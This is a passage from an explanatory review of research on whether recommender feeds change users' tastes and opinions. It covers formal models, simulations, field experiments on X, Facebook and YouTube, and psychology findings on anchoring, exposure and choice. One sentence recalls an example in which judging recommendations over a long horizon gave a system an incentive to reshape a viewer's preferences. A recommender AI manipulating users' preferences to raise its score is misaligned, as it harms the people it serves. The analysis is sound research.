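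The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so a user who initially liked q at all ends up perfectly aligned with it, and one who initially disliked it ends up perfectly opposed.

Nadia lost most of her taste for gardening without watching any gardening videos because the second line of the update treats liking as a share of a fixed total, so more of one taste means less of another. Without that line, her liking for gardening would have stayed at 0.6 while her liking for cooking grew past it. A real person may well behave as the model predicts because her evenings are limited, but she might still love gardening.

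The model also shows that a recommender can get nearly the same score whichever way it changes a user's tastes. Dean and Morgenstern measure a recommender's regret, meaning the total amount by which the user's liking for each recommendation falls short of the perfect score of 1. If the feed shows Nadia cooking forever, the regret is about 0.40. If it shows her gardening forever, her tastes turn the other way and the regret is about 0.92. Over a hundred videos, she would rate the cooking feed 0.996 on average and the gardening feed 0.991, even though the two feeds would leave her with nearly opposite tastes. A recommender can score almost perfectly by finding anything the user mildly likes and repeating it.

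A fully personalized feed gives each user the available item closest to their tastes. Each user's preference then converges on that item, so people who began with slightly different tastes end up alike. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. It differs from polarization, in which the population splits into two opposed camps. Hązła and colleagues had earlier shown that, under the same kind of preference update, polarization occurs when everyone sees the same content. Personalization can avoid that split and produce many small clusters, one around each popular item, with less variety inside each cluster than before.

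Even a close match pulls the user towards itself, so recommending the closest item still shifts her preference. Dean and Morgenstern show that a random mixture can keep the preference closer to where it started. If the stock also included videos about growing food for the kitchen, with coordinates (0.6, 0.8), their method would draw 36% of Nadia's feed from pure cooking and 64% from these videos. This would hold her near her original 0.8 and 0.6, as long as each video affects her less than the one before. But the designer must know her original preference to choose the proportions, and can learn it only by showing her videos, which starts to change it.

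A platform can weaken the loop without losing engagement. Kalimeris and colleagues tested ways to counter amplification on a large live video recommender and found that reducing exposure to potentially objectionable content could raise engagement by up to 2%. That result is about behaviour and doesn't show whether anyone's tastes changed. Facebook's summary of the work (2021) also limits the theoretical finding to "certain user behaviors". Amplification depends on how people respond, and some people tire of repetition.

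### When exposure lowers liking

A simple rule from Jiang and colleagues shows how much depends on that response. If the system keeps showing the same item, let interest change by

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

Interest does not change when it equals −b/k. If k is positive, exposure pushes interest away from that point, and if k is between −2 and 0, exposure pulls interest back to it. In the table, the point is 2 for both users. The user whose interest reinforces itself has k = 0.2 and b = −0.4, and the user whose interest settles has k = −0.2 and b = 0.4.

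| Times shown | Self-feeding, from 3 | Self-feeding, from 1 | Evening out, from 3 | Evening out, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.56 | 2.64 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 0.27 | 2.51 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 8.19 | −4.19 | 2.11 | 1.89 |

Changing two signs in the model makes the user grow bored instead of increasingly enthusiastic. Their tastes even out as they lose interest in a favourite and warm slightly to something unfamiliar, and no amount of repetition makes those tastes extreme.

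Exposure may first strengthen real tastes and then weaken them. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, the marketing scholar Samsun Knight explains the model in "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste" (Journal of Cultural Economics, 2026). The model starts from consumption capital, the idea in economics that experience of a kind of art increases later enjoyment of it. Knight adds staleness, so that enjoyment rises with familiarity up to a point and then falls, in an inverted U.

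Engagement then becomes ambiguous. Low engagement may mean that a song is bad or that the listener hasn't heard enough like it yet, and high engagement may reflect quality or just familiarity. Knight describes two ways a platform goes wrong as a result.

A platform can correctly predict how familiarity affects enjoyment and still not look far enough ahead. Suppose a familiar style gives a listener 5 points of enjoyment per song, while an unfamiliar one gives 2 at first and a point more with each hearing, up to 8. After three songs, the unfamiliar style has given 9 points in total and the familiar one 15, so a platform that judges by a short test drops the unfamiliar style. After ten songs, the unfamiliar style would have given 59 points and the familiar one 50. Knight notes that platforms usually run tests for weeks or months, while a taste for a genre can take years to form. Knight imagines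 such a platform in charge of music in 1978, testing early hip-hop on listeners used to disco and rejecting it. Nobody can check what would have happened, and hip-hop might still have found an audience in other ways, but the example shows how an accurate short-term forecast can miss a taste that develops later.

A platform can also mistake the effect of repetition for a song's quality. Suppose song A is worth 8 points to a listener who hears it once a week and 4 to one who hears it every day, while song B is always worth 4. A platform that plays A daily and B occasionally records 4 for both and concludes that the songs are equally good. Its predictions are correct as long as it keeps playing A every day, and its records contain no evidence that it should play A less often. Knight calls this state a self-confirming equilibrium. According to Dolan's (2026) description of the mathematics in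 *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, a platform that makes this mistake eventually stops exploring.

The model's main result is therefore that listeners can be better off with a less accurate recommender. Moderate errors rest the overplayed songs and give unfamiliar ones a chance to become familiar, while large errors just produce bad recommendations. Knight checked the equations with a thousand simulated trials but no real listeners, so the model shows that greater accuracy can fail to bring greater satisfaction, but not how often this happens. Knight expects a larger catalogue to make matters worse. This need not conflict with Jiang's advice to enlarge the stock, because a larger stock helped there only when the system had to try new items. It sped up the drift for the two systems with perfect knowledge.

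Knight wants platforms to explore more and to judge their recommendations over longer periods. But in the prank example, judging recommendations over a long period is what gave the system an incentive to change its viewer's preferences.

Di Matteo and Sacco (2026), in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, also model a listener's taste as something that changes with each encounter. They ask how algorithms, social influence and cultural institutions together determine whether a national music market stays diverse. In an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found that improving the recommender made viewing less concentrated, moving plays from a few hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles. This result describes the audience as a whole, and individual viewers could still narrow their habits.

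### Restaurants that vanish without anyone going off them

Behaviour can also drift through a loop that does not involve liking. Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, simulated about three years of restaurant recommendations in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They took the daily schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 residents per area from phone location data and changed only where each meal out took place. The recommender offered 20 restaurants within reach that still had room. Each simulated week, it retrained on the previous four months of visits, including those it had caused. In a control version, it trained only once, at the start.

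The simulated residents have schedules and locations but no tastes that could change. In the main setting, they always choose from the 20 recommended restaurants, with probabilities that depend on the algorithm's scores. Their behaviour still changed, and by the end, between 21% and 71% of the restaurants that residents had originally visited were getting no simulated visits, depending on the city and the algorithm, compared with 5% to 30% in the control version. A restaurant that went four months without a visit dropped out of the training data, and the system stopped recommending it.

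The loop also changed whom people met. The algorithm that best predicted past behaviour sent residents back to their own most-visited restaurants. It left people 15–21% more segregated by income than their real visits had, and about three quarters of that increase came from retraining. Two algorithms that relied more on other people's visits reduced segregation, and retraining reduced it further. The model included no psychology, so the design of the algorithm determined the direction of the drift.

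Someone reading the log after three years might conclude that a resident had lost interest in Thai food, when the Thai restaurant had dropped off the list. The resident's revealed preference would have changed without any induced preference shift. Real diners would refuse some suggestions, and they might come to like the places they kept visiting. Refusals alone don't seem to remove the effect on segregation. When Weng and colleagues let Boston residents follow between 25% and 75% of the recommendations, the algorithms still ranked in the same order from most to least segregating.

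A simple correction worked better than a personalized one. Moving less popular restaurants up everyone's list cut the number of restaurants without visits by 54–75% in Boston and reduced predictive accuracy by less than 15%. Matching each person's list to their own past share of less popular restaurants had little effect, ranging from an 8.7% reduction to a slight increase. People had visited few of these restaurants before, so lists that matched their history included few of them.

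### What decides the direction

Myopic training and context swapping address the incentive to change users, but the loops above run without that incentive. The feed recommended cooking to Nadia because she liked it best at that moment, and it would have done so without planning ahead. Her ratings still rose from 0.8 to nearly 1, with the same recommendations on the last day as on the first.

Where a taste ends up depends on whether people react to what they already feel about an item or to how often they have encountered it, and on whether a rest restores their enjoyment. The models make different assumptions about these reactions, so they predict different outcomes for a listener who mildly dislikes opera and hears one aria a week. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, each aria deepens the dislike until it is complete. Under the rule in which interest evens out, the listener's interest rises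 to the same lukewarm level as a former enthusiast's. If Knight's curve is right, the early arias may build an appreciation that later ones wear out.

Even the baseline for measuring drift is open to dispute. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) models users whose choices narrow over time without a recommender. In this model, recommendations widen what each user consumes but make different users' consumption more alike. If that baseline is right, a user whose choices narrowed slowly under a recommender may have kept more variety than they would have without one.

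Jiang and colleagues point out that the main obstacle to choosing among these assumptions is that nobody observes interest directly. A test therefore needs a proxy. Clicks and visits are the easiest to collect, but the restaurant simulation shows that they can shift for years among people who have no tastes to change.

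## Field evidence that feeds change what people think and choose

The models differ on how people respond to what a feed shows them, so answering that question requires evidence from real users. That evidence is hard to get because researchers have to distinguish a change in the person from a change in what the feed offers.

### What a study would have to show

A study needs random assignment because people who choose different feeds already differ. On X in 2023, users who had picked the chronological feed were older and more likely to have a college degree than those on the default algorithmic feed. Comparing the two groups' opinions would mix the effect of the feed with the effects of age and education.

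It also needs a measure of preference that does not come from behaviour on the feed being tested, because that behaviour can change when only the list of options has changed, as in the restaurant simulation. A survey avoids this problem, and so does a choice from a menu that is the same for everyone.

The effect should also last after the feed changes back. If researchers return everyone to the same feed and the groups are alike again a week later, the feed probably affected people's mood or what was on their minds rather than a settled preference.

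Even a study that met all these conditions would not show what kind of change had occurred. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a sceptical blog post, notes that an algorithm can make people's clicks more predictable by helping them discover a YouTube channel whose later videos they will want to watch. The post says preferences have changed only if people want different things while their environment, including their information, stays the same. Researchers could rule out discovery by showing both groups a fair sample of the items before asking what they like, and could rule out a changed belief by correcting the claim behind a new interest and checking whether the interest persists.

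### Seven weeks on X

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this option to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, surveyed them, paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and then surveyed them again. In all, 4,965 people completed the second survey, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

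The study had two experiments. In the final sample, 1,206 people had been using the chronological feed, and about half of them switched to the algorithmic feed. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, and about half of them switched to the chronological one. The researchers compared each group of switchers with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. For the first four outcomes, a positive number means a shift in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

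| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on (95% interval) | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Finding the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 |
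| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. There was no detectable change in either direction in the party people identified with or in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. In the raw figures, 25% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The estimated difference is 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. People who switched the algorithm on were also 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans,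 such as inflation, immigration and crime, with an interval of 0.7 to 8.7. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The experiment randomly assigned participants to feeds and measured their attitudes separately from their behaviour on the feed. It did not test whether the changes lasted after participants returned to their old feed, because they answered the second survey while still using the assigned one.

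The changes in opinion look more like changes in belief than changes in preference. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. News organizations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 21.5% and 27% respectively. The algorithmic feed also showed more conservative posts. People who switched it on therefore encountered different claims about a prosecution and a war, and their views of both changed. Policy priorities are closer to preferences, but a person may rank crime higher either because they care more about it or because they now believe there is more of it, and the ranking alone doesn't show which.

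### Why switching the algorithm off did not undo its effects

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect, although the experiment had enough participants that it would very probably have detected the reversal of a shift of 0.12 standard deviations. That comparison had three times as many people as the other comparison, and its P value of 0.45 for all attitudes combined implies a margin of error of less than 0.05 standard deviations either way.

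Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people began to follow. Those who switched the algorithm on became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts (interval 0.5 to 7.0), and the increase was clearest for conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so these choices still affect what the user sees after the algorithm is off. The researchers measured this effect by comparing the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had never switched it on. There was no such difference before the experiment.

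A user may follow a new account because it suits tastes they already had or because their tastes are starting to change. Either way, the lasting change could be in the list of accounts they follow rather than in the user. If someone keeps their new opinions after the algorithmic feed is turned off, that may be because they are still reading the activists they followed while it was on. To test whether the opinions themselves last, a study would have to restore the old list as well as the old feed setting.

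Experiments in which people stopped using a platform fit this explanation, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization.

But the people who switched the algorithm off may also never have been affected by it. Nobody surveyed them before they first used the algorithmic feed. Users who deliberately choose a chronological feed may want more control over what they read and may react differently when they lose that control. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted the two samples to match in age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits.

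### The null results on Facebook and Instagram

Earlier and larger experiments had found no political effects. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of consenting users for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that replacing algorithmic feeds with chronological ones greatly changed the political content people saw and reduced their activity, but did not detectably change their political attitudes. Another experiment in the project removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. People saw much less political news, but Princeton's school of public affairs reports that neither polarization nor individual attitudes changed (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

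In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much content 23,377 users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such sources made up 36% of the content these users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. While the treatment was still running, the researchers measured eight attitudes, including affective polarization, positions on issues and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations, and the results ruled out effects of 0.12 or more on any of the attitudes.

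Partisanship and affective polarization did not change in either the Meta experiments or the X experiment. The results for attitudes to issues did differ, and this could be due to several differences in what users saw and what the researchers changed.

Political content made up about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook in 2020, compared with nearly half of the posts in both kinds of feed on X. The two teams classified posts differently, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. Nyhan and colleagues add that most people get only a small part of their information from social media, and that people are especially hard to persuade during a heated election.

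The direction of the change to the feed may matter too. Guess and colleagues switched an algorithm off for people who had already chosen whom to follow, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect when they did that on X either. The explanation based on followed accounts works less well for the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, which pushed down posts from like-minded accounts even if the user followed them. Still, more than a third of the content came from like-minded accounts, and participants were more likely than the control group to engage with such a post when they saw one. Nyhan and colleagues avoided increasing one-sided content for ethical reasons, and note that increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them. Their experiment also couldn't undo any effects of participants' previous years on Facebook.

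A later experiment shows that changing the feeds of established users can affect polarization. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change desktop feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. One favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another inserted news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

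On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In an earlier experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing hostility between the parties and contempt for democracy lower in people's feeds. The experiment had 1,256 participants, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Stray and colleagues put its effect at 2.1 degrees after ten days.

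Warmth towards a party is a kind of liking, so these experiments come closer to showing a change in liking than the findings on attitudes to Trump and Ukraine do. But people may have warmed to the other side because they learned something about it, especially when the new posts contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. Stray and colleagues also ran their last survey while the extension was still changing the feeds, so the result shows that the effect can continue under a new ranking but not whether it would last after a return to the old one.

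### Recommendations that changed viewing but hardly changed minds

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like website that used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In three experiments, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each next video from four recommendations. Under the balanced system, two of the four shared the political slant of the video just watched and two opposed it. Under the slanted system, three shared it and one opposed it. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before watching and immediately afterwards.

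Compared with the balanced system, the slanted system raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. If participants had clicked at random, the change in the available videos would have moved the shares by about 12 points, so their choices shifted no more than the options did. As with the restaurants, someone looking only at the log could mistake a change in the options for a change in taste.

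Participants' opinions barely moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slanted system significantly changed policy attitudes in only two comparisons, both in the third experiment. It moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who began with a conservative video by 0.05. The surveys could detect persuasion, because moderates using the slanted system gave slightly more conservative answers if their first video was conservative than if it was liberal.

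A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommenders radicalize people by showing them increasingly extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at one level. Nearly 90% of participants said they had learned something new, but the increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions.

The sessions averaged 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues point out that this is much longer than the median exposure of 101 seconds in comparable persuasion experiments. It is still far too short to test how a taste develops over months. They also cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but again had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

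### Tastes in books and films

A recommender's target is usually a taste for some kind of content, so opinions about Trump or gun control are only indirect evidence about it. Studies of those tastes are more direct, but they have mostly relied on historical ratings, without random assignment.

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, asked whether Amazon's recommendations had made it harder for readers to change their tastes in books. Rystrøm analyzed about 51 million ratings by some 15 million users between 1998 and 2018, using Rakova and Chowdhury's Barrier-to-Exit measure, which estimates how much effort a user needs to show a recommender that their preferences have changed.

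The calculation starts with a reader's score for a category, such as thrillers, in each period t:

c_t = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + mₙrₙ

Each r is the number of stars the reader gave a book, and each m measures, from 0 to 1, how well that book fits the category. The reader's normal range is within two standard deviations of the average of their recent scores. A preference counts as changed when the score goes above this range and later falls below it. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between. If a reader's thriller score rises above the range, then comes back inside it at 9, 7 and 6 before dropping below it, the barrier is 22. A reader with only one intermediate period, scored at 9, would have a barrier of 9.

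After accounting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over twenty years. The trend was highly significant, but Rystrøm does not regard it as a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

The study had no comparison group of readers without recommendations, so changes in the catalogue or in the kind of people who write reviews could have produced the same trend. Amazon's system probably learns more from browsing and buying than from reviews, so ratings are only an indirect measure of what it learns from. The barrier is defined only for the roughly 50,000 readers whose preferences changed according to the formula, so the analysis leaves out anyone so attached to thrillers that they never left the category. A falling score for thrillers could also reflect a change in discovery, belief or liking, and the study does not separate these.

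Research on MovieLens, a non-commercial film-recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota, gives little sign of recommenders narrowing tastes. Rystrøm describes a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which the films that users encountered became slightly less diverse over time, but less so for people who followed the recommendations than for those who did not. This fits the model by Aridor and colleagues in which people's choices narrow without a recommender. However, people who follow recommendations may differ from others in ways that affect the variety of their viewing.

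*Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) examined users' ratings on MovieLens from 2015 to 2018. People rated a wider range of films as they used the site, but their preferences among broad groups of films stayed relatively fixed. This looks more like people discovering films within their existing tastes than changing what they like. However, MovieLens asks new users which groups of films they like and bases its first recommendations on their answers. The ratings therefore cannot show whether tastes would have stayed as stable if the site had started with different recommendations.

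### Evidence that changing people pays

The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can change what people think, but much weaker evidence that the feed changed their views because the platform benefited. That explanation requires people with changed preferences to bring the platform more of what it maximizes, and the ranking to respond to that gain. Simulated recommenders have responded to such gains, but most of the field studies were not designed to look for this.

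Engagement rose along with the conservative shift on X, but the algorithmic feed could have kept people there longer even if nobody's opinions had changed. Its posts averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed, and more of them came from entertainment accounts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for attention. Even a myopic feed, which ranks only for immediate engagement, could have that effect.

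The experiments by Liu and colleagues show that engagement can rise or fall without much change in opinion. In one, slanted recommendations made moderates who started with a liberal video stay 7.3 minutes longer, while in another they made moderates who started with a conservative video leave 4.9 minutes earlier. The researchers suggest that the "moderates" in their samples leaned somewhat liberal and may have disliked a run of conservative videos. If so, the time they spent depended on how well the videos suited their existing tastes.

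Stray and colleagues found that lowering polarization does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. Under their alternative rankings, people spent 0.32 more minutes per day on X, but 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit. This result and Kalimeris and colleagues' finding that showing less objectionable content could raise engagement both count against the claim that platforms profit from making users more extreme. But both interventions changed the posts people saw, and perhaps also the people themselves. If the new posts were attractive enough, they could have raised time on X even if a calmer user is worth less to X than an angry one.

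Rystrøm set out to test the commercial explanation. HeSTARTING from the writer Shoshana Zuboff's "prediction imperative", the idea that companies which profit from predicting behaviour eventually find it easiest to shape that behaviour. This theory predicts a rising barrier, but finding one on Amazon alone cannot show that profit was the cause. Rystrøm therefore calls for measures that would let researchers compare commercial recommenders with non-commercial ones.

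An extension of the X experiment could test part of the claim more directly. After seven weeks on different feeds, both groups would see the same posts, chosen regardless of which accounts they had begun to follow. If people whose opinions had shifted engaged more with these posts than the others did, and continued to do so, the platform would be gaining engagement from the shift. A second survey then would show whether the new opinions had lasted. Showing that X's ranking had responded to the gain in engagement would still require evidence about how the company trained and selected its algorithm.

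## How exposure and questioning change what users say they prefer

A recommender's log can change even when users' tastes have not, but until recently it was hard to ask large numbers of people what they prefer. Most users ignore surveys, and a single rating reveals little about the next thousand videos. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which describes a way to steer a feed with plain-language requests, notes that signals other than engagement are sparse. It gives the example of a user who wants long, thoughtful history videos but has seldom clicked on any, so a log would contain almost no evidence of that preference.

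Language models have made such statements far more useful, because a model can apply one sentence to items the user has never seen. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared written profiles of users' preferences with collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's response from the responses of people with similar histories. The profiles predicted substantially better for users with little history and remained competitive as histories grew. Predictions were best when they combined the profiles, the collaborative filtering data and a table of features that a language model extracted from the profiles.

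*Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for reviews. Across eight language models and three datasets, giving the models a user's own reviews made their predictions of that user's ratings about as good as those of matrix factorization, a standard collaborative filtering method. Reviews may add less to a system that already has plenty of data. *How Much Do Reviews Really Contribute?* (2026) argues that researchers still do not understand well what review text adds to a well-tuned collaborative model.

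All of this concerns prediction, and a written profile may predict Nadia's ratings well just because the same feed shaped both.

### Ratings move towards a displayed prediction

Many sites show a predicted or average rating next to an item and then invite the user to rate it. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues tested how this affects ratings by asking members of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films. When no prediction was displayed, people's new ratings were fairly consistent with their old ones. For some films, the site displayed a false prediction one star above or below the person's original rating, and the new ratings moved in the same direction. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, the researchers also wanted to know whether users notice when a system manipulates its predictions. Users do notice to some extent, but they don't necessarily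 correct each rating for it.

Psychologists call this effect anchoring. It may change only the rating a person reports, or it may change how much they enjoy the film. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, a 2013 paper by Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang, reduced the role of memory by asking people to rate television programmes immediately after watching them. Ratings still followed the displayed prediction. The effect was proportional to how far the prediction had been falsely adjusted and depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they treated the prediction as information rather than merely repeating a number they had just seen.

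In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured a related effect on a working social news site. They randomly gave some of 101,281 comments a single positive or negative vote as soon as the comments appeared. The fake positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final scores by 25% on average. The fake negative vote had no lasting effect because other readers corrected it. Readers saw other people's ratings rather than a personal prediction, but the votes that followed would have looked like thousands of independent opinions in the site's data.

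Collecting more ratings reduces the random error in a recommender's target but does not remove the bias from anchoring. If people's ratings scatter at random by about one star around what they really think, the average of 100 ratings will typically be off by 0.1 stars, and the average of 10,000 by 0.01. If a displayed prediction also raises every rating by 0.3 stars, both averages will be 0.3 stars too high, and the larger sample will make the wrong average look more certain.

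It also matters whether the prediction changes the rating a user reports or how much she likes the item. Suppose Nadia's liking for a series is worth 3 stars, the system displays a prediction of 4, and seeing it pulls her 30% of the way toward that number. She answers 3.3, and the system adopts 3.3 as its new prediction.

| | Only her answer is pulled | Her liking is pulled |
|---|---|---|
| First answer (prediction 4) | 3.30 | 3.30 |
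| Second answer (prediction 3.3) | 3.09 | 3.30 |
| Third answer | 3.03 | 3.30 |
| Her liking afterwards | 3.00 | 3.30 |

In the first case, repeated questions gradually undo the error. In the second, the system's mistaken estimate has become accurate, so further questions cannot reveal the original mistake. The experiments on ratings cannot fully distinguish the two cases because they record only ratings.

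A platform can reduce the influence of its predicted rating on a user's answer by hiding the prediction until the user has answered. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, looked for ways of displaying ratings that bias people less. Hiding the prediction does not help if the user saw it before watching, and users can still guess from an item's place at the top of a feed that the system expects them to like it.

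### Repetition changes liking in both directions

An item can become more appealing because it is familiar. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), Robert Zajonc showed students nonsense words up to 25 times each, then asked how good they thought each word's meaning was. The more often students had seen a word, the better they rated its meaning. The words themselves could not explain this result, because different students saw different words most often. Zajonc found the same pattern with invented Chinese-style characters and yearbook photographs of strangers.

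Robert Bornstein's review *Exposure and Affect* (1989) combined more than 200 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. On that estimate, exposure accounts for about 7% of the variation in liking. This is a small effect for one person and one picture, but it could matter when a recommender system repeats a category for years. Bornstein also found a larger effect when people did not recognize what they had seen, so users who wanted to correct their answers for the effect of repetition would often not know which ones to correct.

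In *A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect*, Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises with repeated exposure and then falls. The pattern depends on how closely people pay attention. When Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004) played pieces of music up to 32 times, people who listened closely liked them more at first and less later, while those who heard them in the background liked them more and more.

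Repeated exposure can have the opposite effect when people dislike an item at first. In a 1972 experiment by Brickman, Redfield and colleagues, people who initially disliked abstract paintings liked them even less after repeated viewing. Exposure can also make people like bad paintings less. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and colleagues repeatedly showed students works by the popular painter Thomas Kinkade during a lecture course, and the students came to like them less. The researchers suggest that repeated viewing helped the students see the paintings' flaws.

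The 1972 result fits Dean and Morgenstern's rule, under which repetition deepens a dislike, while the rise and fall of liking in the later meta-analysis fits Knight's model of songs that grow stale. Most of the experiments repeated one unfamiliar item within an hour or so, whereas a feed shows a thousand different cooking videos over a year. A person might tire of one recipe long before tiring of cooking, so neither result shows how a feed changes preferences.

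Repeated exposure to a subject can make people like it more or less. If a platform's feed has shown all its users the same thing, the platform cannot average out this shift by surveying more of them, even if they answer honestly.

### Choosing something and then liking it

People using a feed also make choices, if only between watching a video and scrolling past it. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Jack Brehm asked 225 women to rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a desk lamp, and then let most of them choose one of two products to take home. When they rated the products again, they tended to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower, particularly when the choice had been close. Brehm argued that people do this to reduce the discomfort of having given something up.

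Dan Ariely and Michael Norton offered a broader explanation in *How Actions Create – Not Just Reveal – Preferences* (2008). People infer what they like from what they did, often forgetting that circumstances led them to do it. Someone who let a video play because the remote control was out of reach may later remember having picked it, and may then pick a similar one. Hao reasoned similarly when he decided what kind of person he was from the content of his feed.

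*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that Brehm's method could produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 7 for the toaster and 5 for the lamp, but she is careless on the first form and rates both 6. Offered the two, she will probably take the toaster, because she already prefers it. If she fills in the second form more carefully, she rates them 7 and 5. The chosen item has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, although her liking for each is unchanged. In support of this, Chen and Risen found a similar spread between items when people rated them twice before making any choice.

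Later experiments removed the artefact. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had people choose between holiday destinations they could not see, so their choices could not reveal their tastes. Afterwards, people still gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed some of them the photograph they had rejected. Many did not notice and went on to explain why they had picked it. When they chose between the same two faces again, they were more likely to pick the one they had originally rejected.

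A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, covered 43 studies designed to avoid the artefact and estimated an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Sharot and colleagues retested some people two and a half to three years after they had chosen between destinations and still found the effect.

The evidence therefore favours Ariely and Norton's main claim, though choices change some preferences more than others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how preferences form and concludes that choices change preferences most often when those preferences are initially weak or uncertain. A feed constantly offers such choices, because most of its videos are new to the viewer. Someone who has just come across two cooking channels and tapped one has very little else to base a preference on, whereas someone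 who has loved Bach for thirty years is unlikely to lose interest after skipping one cantata.

### Questions that help create their answers

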